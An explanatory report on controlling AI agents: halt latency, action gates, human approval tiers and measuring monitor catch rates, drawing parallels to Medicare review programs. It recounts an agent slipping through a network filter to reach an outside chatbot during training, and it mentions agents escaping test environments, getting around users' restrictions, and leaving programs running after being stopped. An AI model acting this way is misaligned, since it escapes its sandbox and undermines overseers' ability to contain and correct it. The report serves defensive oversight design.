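On September 20, 2026, OpenAI had to shut down a training run manually after an agent found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees stopped it roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

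OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a faster method, in which a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so a failure does not leave models running unwatched.

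How much an agent can do before it stops depends on its speed, v, and on three delays:

v × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

The table applies this to three speeds. The first is for an agent that takes an action every five seconds, which is a plausible but assumed speed. The second is for 1,000 such agents with the same fault, which a company might run at once. The last column is for an agent that has written a program to make requests for it at 130 a second, about the most that Fatmi's checker could process.

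| Time until the agent stops | One agent | 1,000 agents | A program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (halt only) | 7 actions | 7,000 | 4,550 |
| 12 minutes 35 seconds (alert, then an immediate halt) | 151 | 151,000 | about 98,000 |
| 2 hours 42 minutes (as in September) | 1,944 | 1.9 million | 1.3 million |

A person could review seven actions, and perhaps reverse them, one at a time. But the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. If the new system had been in place in September and had acted on the alert at once, the agent would still have run for more than 12 minutes, with the halt taking less than 5 percent of that time. Halting in 10 seconds instead of 35 would have prevented only five more of the single agent's actions, while an alert after two minutes instead of 12 would have prevented 120 more.

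Interrupting an agent partway through a task limits the harm if the harm builds up with each action. If an agent is copying customer records to the wrong server, 1,000 at a time, stopping it after seven actions exposes 7,000 customers instead of 151,000. Interrupting the agent does not help once it has sent an email or deleted a database with a single command. An interruption can prevent that kind of harm only if it comes before the action, which makes it a gate.

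Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, used in the company's own tests, that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task protects against an agent that would try another way out after being blocked once.

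Ending the task is a harsh response to a false alarm, though it does little harm in a test that someone can rerun. OpenAI chose a milder response for users' long sessions. A monitor can pause the work and alert the user if it detects signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a safety limit, and the user resumes the work if nothing is wrong. Because the monitor checks the whole sequence of actions, it could also detect harm that no single action reveals, such as a report that contains another client's data. However, if it pauses the work in the middle of the night, the work may not resume until the user wakes up.

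Stopping the model does not necessarily stop what it has started. A program that the agent launched on another server may keep making requests after the model stops, so the operator also needs a way to cancel the agent's access to that server.

Interrupting an agent can also do harm. An agent stopped while moving customer records between databases may have deleted some from the old one without yet writing them to the new one. Patil and colleagues suggest letting users require that a task either finish completely or return everything to its starting point. An overseer could then stop an agent on a weak suspicion and lose only the time the task had taken. Otherwise, someone has to work out which records are missing before it is safe to restart the agent or leave it off.

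## Assigning checks by risk and track record

No single check suits every action an AI agent takes. Medicare has the same problem with home health agencies, which send nurses and therapists to patients' homes. Since 2019 it has let agencies in some states choose between review before payment and an audit afterward, and has offered lighter checks to those with good records.

### Home health agencies choose their check

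CMS's *Review Choice Demonstration for Home Health Services (RCD)* lists Illinois, Ohio, Texas, North Carolina, Florida and Oklahoma as the states the program currently covers. If CMS gets approval for the paperwork, California agencies will have until December 16, 2026 to make their first choice, for billing periods that begin on or after January 18, 2027.

An agency starts by choosing between two kinds of review, both of which cover all its claims. In pre-claim review, it sends the patient's records to a Medicare contractor before submitting the final bill. CMS's *Supporting Statement Part A* explains that the contractor has 10 days to answer. Medicare will probably pay the claim if the contractor approves the request. If the contractor rejects it, the agency gets detailed reasons and can correct and resubmit the request as often as it likes. One request can cover several 30-day billing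 periods. If the agency bills without first requesting review, the contractor reviews the claim before paying it and reduces the payment by 25 percent, even if the claim is valid.

The agency can start treating the patient before it sends the request, so pre-claim review can hold up Medicare's payment but not the care. Under the other option, postpayment review, Medicare pays as usual and examines the claims later. An agency that doesn't choose gets postpayment review.

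After six months, an agency qualifies for lighter checks if the contractor has approved at least 90 percent of its requests or claims, with a minimum of 10. The agency can then have the contractor check only 5 percent of its claims, have it review a random sample after payment, or stay in full pre-claim review.

When the program began in Illinois, about 60 percent of agencies qualified for lighter checks because of their record in an earlier pilot, but only 24 percent chose them, according to Home Health & Hospice Week's *Illinois Agencies' RCD Choices May Surprise You*. The head of the state's trade association explained that agencies in pre-claim review could fix a documentation error repeatedly without penalty, needed fewer documents, and knew early whether Medicare was likely to pay.

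CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) shows the same preference across the six states.

| Type of review | Agencies, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|
| Pre-claim review of everything | 2,798 |
| Postpayment review of everything | 849 |
| Spot check of 5% | 466 |
| Random sample after payment | 209 |
| Few reviews, but 25% less pay | 52 |

In 2024, CMS withdrew the last option, which let agencies avoid reviews by giving up a quarter of their revenue. Hardly any had chosen it, which suggests that the paperwork costs most of them much less than that.

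### What the demonstration achieved

Contractors approved 97 percent of pre-claim requests in fiscal 2024 and 84 percent of the claims they reviewed in other ways. The two figures aren't comparable, because agencies can resubmit a pre-claim request and different kinds of agency may choose each type of review.

The 97 percent figure is also weak evidence of how often agencies get a request right the first time. In a similar program for rehabilitation hospitals, CMS counts each request only once, however many attempts it takes, when deciding whether a hospital has met its target. If it does the same for home health, an agency could earn lighter checks by resubmitting requests until they are approved.

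Medicare's home health spending in the six states fell from about $3 billion in the second half of fiscal 2018 to $2.3 billion in the second half of fiscal 2024. The program may have caused some of the drop, but CMS did not compare these states with others. More than half of the drop came by March 2020, when Texas had only just joined and Florida, North Carolina and Oklahoma had not yet joined. Medicare also changed how it paid for home health in January 2020, and the pandemic began soon afterward.

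CMS estimates that the program costs it $98.4 million a year and costs the agencies $33.8 million. Spending in the six states was about $4.7 billion in fiscal 2024, so the program would have to cut that spending by 2.1 percent to cover CMS's cost and 2.8 percent to cover both. Contractors turned down 66,096 requests and claims that year, and each refusal would have to save almost $1,500 on average to cover CMS's cost. Nearly nine in ten were pre-claim requests that the agency could correct and resubmit, so many probably saved nothing. The program is therefore likely to pay for itself only if it also discourages improper claims.

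The president of the home care industry's national association estimated that the Illinois pilot had cut Medicare spending there by about $100 million a year, according to RACmonitor's *Pre-Claim Review Demonstration Slated for December*. CMS said in a reply to public comments that it expected savings to exceed costs, but gave no calculation.

The effect on patients is even less clear. One commenter asked CMS to report on access to care, but CMS said only that it would consider sharing more information. Its statistics for fiscal 2024 include no measure of access. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, objected to the earlier pilot because reviewers refused legitimate claims over trivial paperwork defects. Agencies can start care without waiting, but one that expects trouble with a patient's paperwork may turn the patient away, and a count of approved requests would not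 include that patient.

A good paperwork record also doesn't show that an agency is honest. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, estimate that fraudulent agencies billed 3.4 percent of Medicare's home health spending in 2008. These agencies tended to rely on doctors who referred very large numbers of patients, to give unusually uniform care, and to treat healthier patients than average. A reviewer who reads one patient's file at a time could easily miss all three signs. CMS lets its fraud investigators examine claims that have already passed pre-claim review, though some agencies complain that this duplicates work.

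*Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Enhancing Medicare Prepayment Reviews* (Asher, 2025) proposes using such patterns to score individual claims and sending human reviewers the ones where a review is likely to save the most. This would use reviewers' time better than checking every claim an agency submits, if CMS also reviewed a random sample of low-scoring claims.

### Small samples and second chances

In another Medicare program, Targeted Probe and Educate, contractors select providers with high denial rates or billing that differs sharply from their peers', according to CMS's *Report to Congress on the Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs*. A contractor reviews 20 to 40 claims, explains the mistakes to the provider one on one, and repeats this for up to three rounds. CMS's *Targeted Probe and Educate (TPE)* (2026) states that the reviews can take place before or after payment.

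According to CMS's *Targeted Probe and Educate*, a provider that passes is free of reviews on that topic for at least a year unless its billing changes significantly. One that fails all three rounds may face review of every claim before payment, or a repayment demand extrapolated from a sample. CGS, one of the contractors, may also recommend removing the provider from Medicare, according to its *Targeted Probe and Educate (TPE)*. CGS can end the reviews early if a provider's error rate falls below 25 percent.

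Pass rates have varied widely. CSSC Operations' *Pre-Payment Review Results for Home Health Services Medical Necessity* reports that 73 of 102 home health agencies passed in late 2024. CSSC Operations reported that 14 of 21 passed the following quarter. But in late 2018, only 2 of the 76 first-round reviews that CGS completed ended in a pass, according to AAPC, an association for medical coders.

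An agency that gets several rounds of review is more likely to pass one by luck. Suppose 30 percent of its claims contain errors, and it passes a round if fewer than 25 percent of 20 sampled claims do. It has about a 24 percent chance of passing any one round. If it changes nothing, it has a 56 percent chance of passing at least one of three.

Small samples with feedback would also work for an agent's common mistakes, such as saving documents in the wrong folder, but not for rare ones. A sample of 40 actions has only a one in three chance of including a mistake that happens once in 100 actions.

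### Exempting reliable providers

Some insurers drop prior authorization for providers they usually approve, an arrangement often called gold carding. CMS exempts a hospital outpatient department that has made at least 10 requests and had at least 90 percent of them approved. In fiscal 2024, 257 departments were exempt.

Texas requires an insurer to exempt a doctor from prior authorization for a service if the insurer has approved at least 90 percent of that doctor's requests for it. Only about 3 percent of the state's doctors and other providers earned an exemption at first, according to the state insurance department. Many doctors made fewer than five requests for any one service, the minimum needed to qualify. Exemptions save busy specialists a good deal of work but do little for doctors who order many different services a few times each.

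Neither the Texas count nor CMS's statistics include exempt providers' later error rates, so they don't show whether exemptions make providers less careful. Even a measured rise in errors wouldn't prove it, because some weaker providers pass the test by chance. Suppose half of all hospitals submit acceptable requests 95 percent of the time and the other half 80 percent. On a test of 10 requests, 91 percent of the better hospitals would reach the target, but so would 38 percent of the weaker ones. About 3 in 10 exempt hospitals would then be the weaker kind, and the exempt group's error rate would be higher after the test than during it, even if no hospital had become less careful.

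### Sorting an agent's actions

A 90 percent target makes sense for claims, since a typical mistake costs Medicare a limited sum and many mistakes are only missing paperwork. It would be much too low for an agent that can send payments. The overseer has to set a standard for each kind of action, based on how much harm would remain after someone noticed a mistake.

If p is the base rate of harm, L the loss from one harmful action, and ρ the share of the loss that is still recoverable when someone usually notices, the expected lasting loss per action is:

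p × L × (1 − ρ)

A longer detection lag raises this by lowering ρ. Three thresholds then separate four tiers.

- With the values assumed in the earlier cost comparison, an automated gate costs about 1.1 cents per action and stops 83 percent of the harm. It is worthwhile when the lasting loss is more than about 1.3 cents per action.
- If a person spends a minute on an action the gate has passed, at $60 an hour, and catches 60 percent of the harm still present, human approval is worthwhile above about $10.
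- Even with both checks, about 7 percent of the harm gets through. If a person could do the task safely in 10 minutes, the overseer should prohibit the agent from doing it when the lasting loss is above about $130.

The table applies these thresholds to an agent that handles administration for a small company. The inputs are all illustrative, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

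| Action | Loss if harmful | Usual detection lag | Recoverable by then | Base rate | Lasting loss per action | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search files, write drafts | $10 | 1 day | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | $0.001 | Runs freely, with sampled audit |
| Edit shared documents | $20 | 2 days | 90% | 1 in 500 | $0.004 | Runs freely, with sampled audit |
| Email colleagues | $100 | 1 day | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | $0.08 | Automated gate |
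| Pay a known supplier | $400 | 30 days | 75% | 1 in 500 | $0.20 | Automated gate |
| Email clients | $2,000 | Weeks, or never | 0% | 1 in 2,000 | $1 | Automated gate |
| Pay a new account | $10,000 | 30 days | 10% | 1 in 250 | $36 | Gate, then human approval |
| Permanently delete client records | $50,000 | Months | 0% | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | Gate, then human approval |
| Send employees' medical records outside the company | $250,000 | Possibly never | 0% | 1 in 500 | $500 | Prohibited |

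The detection lag alone can move an action to another tier. If the company discarded the old versions of its documents before anyone noticed bad edits, it could not recover any of the loss. The lasting loss would rise from 0.4 cents to 4 cents, and edits would need a gate.

The 60 percent catch rate for people is the weakest assumption. Participants caught about that share when supervising an assistant was their main task. In Anthropic's test, people caught only 5 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. At 5 percent, human approval would be worthwhile only above about $118, and neither action in that tier would justify it. The company would do better to rely on the automated gate alone, unless it could make the requests much easier to judge.

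Software also has to recognize each class. It can identify a new account more easily than a sensitive email. An agent could make many small payments that add up to a large amount, so the tiers also need caps on total spending.

### An office agent's day

Suppose the agent has 700 actions to take on an ordinary day: 500 searches and drafts, 120 edits, 40 emails to colleagues, 24 emails to clients, 12 payments to known suppliers, 2 payments to new accounts, 1 permanent deletion, and 1 request to send an employee's medical records to an insurer. The overseer audits 5 percent of the actions that run freely, and each audit costs 10 cents.

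| Tier | Actions | Cost of checks | Expected lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs freely, with sampled audit | 620 | $3.10 | $0.98 |
| Automated gate | 76 | $0.84 | $5.03 |
| Gate, then human approval | 3 | $3.03 | $8.30 |
| Prohibited, so a person does it | 1 | $10.00 | $0 |
| Total | 700 | $16.97 | $14.31 |

The audit costs more than all the harm in its tier. Its purpose is to test the assumed base rates, and the overseer could audit less once those rates seem reliable.

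Using the same check for everything would cost much more.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected lasting loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | $17 | $14 | $31 |
| Automated gate on everything | $8 | $111 | $119 |
| No checks | $0 | $653 | $653 |
| A person approves everything | $117 | $564 | $681 |

The last row assumes that the person spends 10 seconds on each action, almost two hours in all, and catches 13.6 percent of the harm, as Anthropic's testers did. The person's time then costs more than the harm they prevent.

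Most of the savings come from keeping the medical records away from the agent. If the company did that and put an automated gate on everything else, the total would be about $44, only $13 more than with all four tiers. A company with little time to design its checks should therefore start by listing the few things the agent must never do.

### Earning and losing a lighter check

An agent's record might justify moving an action to a lighter tier. A gate stops being worthwhile when the harm it prevents falls below its cost. If M is the lasting loss from one harmful action, r_g the gate's catch rate, c the gate's cost per action and r_a the share of harmful actions that a reviewer recognizes, the rule of three gives the number of clean reviews needed:

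n = (3 × M × r_g) / (c × r_a)

The table assumes that reviewers recognize 90 percent of harmful actions and check every action of each kind, over 250 working days a year.

| Action | Clean reviews needed to drop the gate | Time at this agent's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Email colleagues | 20,000 | 2 years |
| Pay a known supplier | 25,000 | 8 years |
| Email clients | 500,000 | 84 years |

It isn't worth collecting this evidence just to drop a cheap gate. Reviewing 20,000 emails to colleagues would cost $2,000, while dropping the gate would save 44 cents a day.

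Human approval costs far more per action, so dropping it would save more. For payments to new accounts, dropping human approval and keeping only the automated gate would require about 3,100 clean reviews. A single agent would need six years to accumulate that many, but a company running 500 agents with the same model and instructions on similar work could do it in about three days. The reviews have to cover what the agents proposed, including anything that the gate or a person stopped. A record of completed payments alone would leave out the errors that were caught and make the agents look more reliable than they are.

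An action type should lose a lighter check much faster than it earns one. Suppose the company had dropped the gate on emails to colleagues after 20,000 clean reviews, and the next review found a harmful email. The upper bound on the rate of harmful emails would rise to about 1 in 3,800, which is above the 1 in 6,000 threshold where the gate becomes worthwhile. The company should restore the gate until it has found and fixed the cause. If it can't find the cause, it would need about 12,000 more clean reviews to bring the bound back below the threshold.

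Some changes should bring back checks before actions run, even if nothing has gone wrong, such as new tools or permissions, a new kind of task, a sudden jump in activity, or news of an attack that works on similar agents. CMS has comparable rules for screening providers who apply to bill Medicare. A new provider in a high-risk category undergoes a fingerprint check, then drops to moderate screening for later applications. But CMS can raise the level again if it has suspended the provider's payments or revoked its right to bill at any time in the last 10 years.

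A new model version is the most important of these changes, because the old record comes from a different model. Suppose the old version sent 1 harmful email in 7,000, and the overseer thinks the new one has an 80 percent chance of being equally safe and a 20 percent chance of sending harmful emails ten times as often. The expected rate is then 1 in 2,500, which is high enough to justify the gate again.

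Ruling out the tenfold increase would take about 2,300 clean reviews, or 12 weeks of emails to colleagues. The company could finish sooner by running the new version on old requests in a copy of its system and reviewing the actions it proposes. If developers replace their models every few months, no agent will complete a two-year record, so the gates on riskier actions will in practice be permanent.

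### Measuring the gate's mistakes

An overseer who keeps checking actions before they run still needs to know how often the check is wrong. Reviewing a random sample of allowed actions measures how many bad ones the check misses, and reviewing a sample of blocked actions measures how many good ones it stops. Both samples are needed to estimate the catch rate, which is the share of bad actions that the check blocks.

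Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these office agents, and their gates check 76,000 actions in a day and block 400. Reviewers check 100 of the blocked actions and find 20 harmful, which implies that about 80 of the 400 were harmful and 320 were acceptable. They also check 2,000 of the 75,600 allowed actions and find 1 harmful, which implies that about 38 of the allowed actions were harmful. The gates' catch rate is then 80 out of 118, or about 68 percent, and their false positive rate is about 0.4 percent.

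The estimate of wrong stops is fairly good, but the catch rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent, because its estimate depends on a single harmful action among those allowed. One remedy is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Given Anthropic's error rates for auto mode, for example, the actions that the first stage flags and the second clears are about 8 percent of all actions but contain about 60 percent of the harm that gets through. The overseer could review many of these and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

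CMS's check on its home health reviewers shows why blocked items need a separate sample. A second contractor agreed with 681 of 697 decisions, or 97.7 percent. But the reviewers approve almost everything, so a random sample of that size would include only about 22 refusals. The 16 disagreements could all have been wrong refusals, in which case most of the refusals in the sample would be wrong even though overall agreement was 97.7 percent.

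### Official advice on human approval

Governments and developers agree that some actions need a person's approval but disagree about which ones. The most specific guidance is Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released in January 2026. It advises organizations to require approval at important checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, unusual behavior and irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

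A company that took those examples literally would have a person approve 80 of the office agent's 700 daily actions instead of three. At a minute each, the approvals would take an hour and 20 minutes a day, mostly for routine emails, and the person would probably stop reading them carefully. The framework warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system that has worked well before. It leaves organizations to set their own checkpoints, so they could reasonably require approval only for messages with sensitive contents and payments above some amount.

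The EU AI Act bases its human oversight rule, Article 14, on what a system is used for. The rule applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. A company could meet this requirement with good monitoring and a stop button. The article requires approval of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An ordinary office agent could send a large payment without coming under Article 14.

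OpenAI's 2025 guide to building agents recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until the developer has more confidence in the agent. This makes the approval requirement temporary, much like Medicare's for home health agencies, whereas Singapore bases the requirement on the action itself. In auto mode, Anthropic lets a classifier decide most cases but advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

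Relaxing approval as confidence grows makes sense for refunds, which are fairly small and frequent enough for a company to collect a meaningful record soon. It is much riskier for deleting a main database, which an agent may do so rarely that years without a mistake would be almost no evidence that it is reliable. None of these documents sets a minimum share of harmful actions that reviewers must catch, so a company could follow all of them even if its reviewers stopped only one dangerous command in seven.
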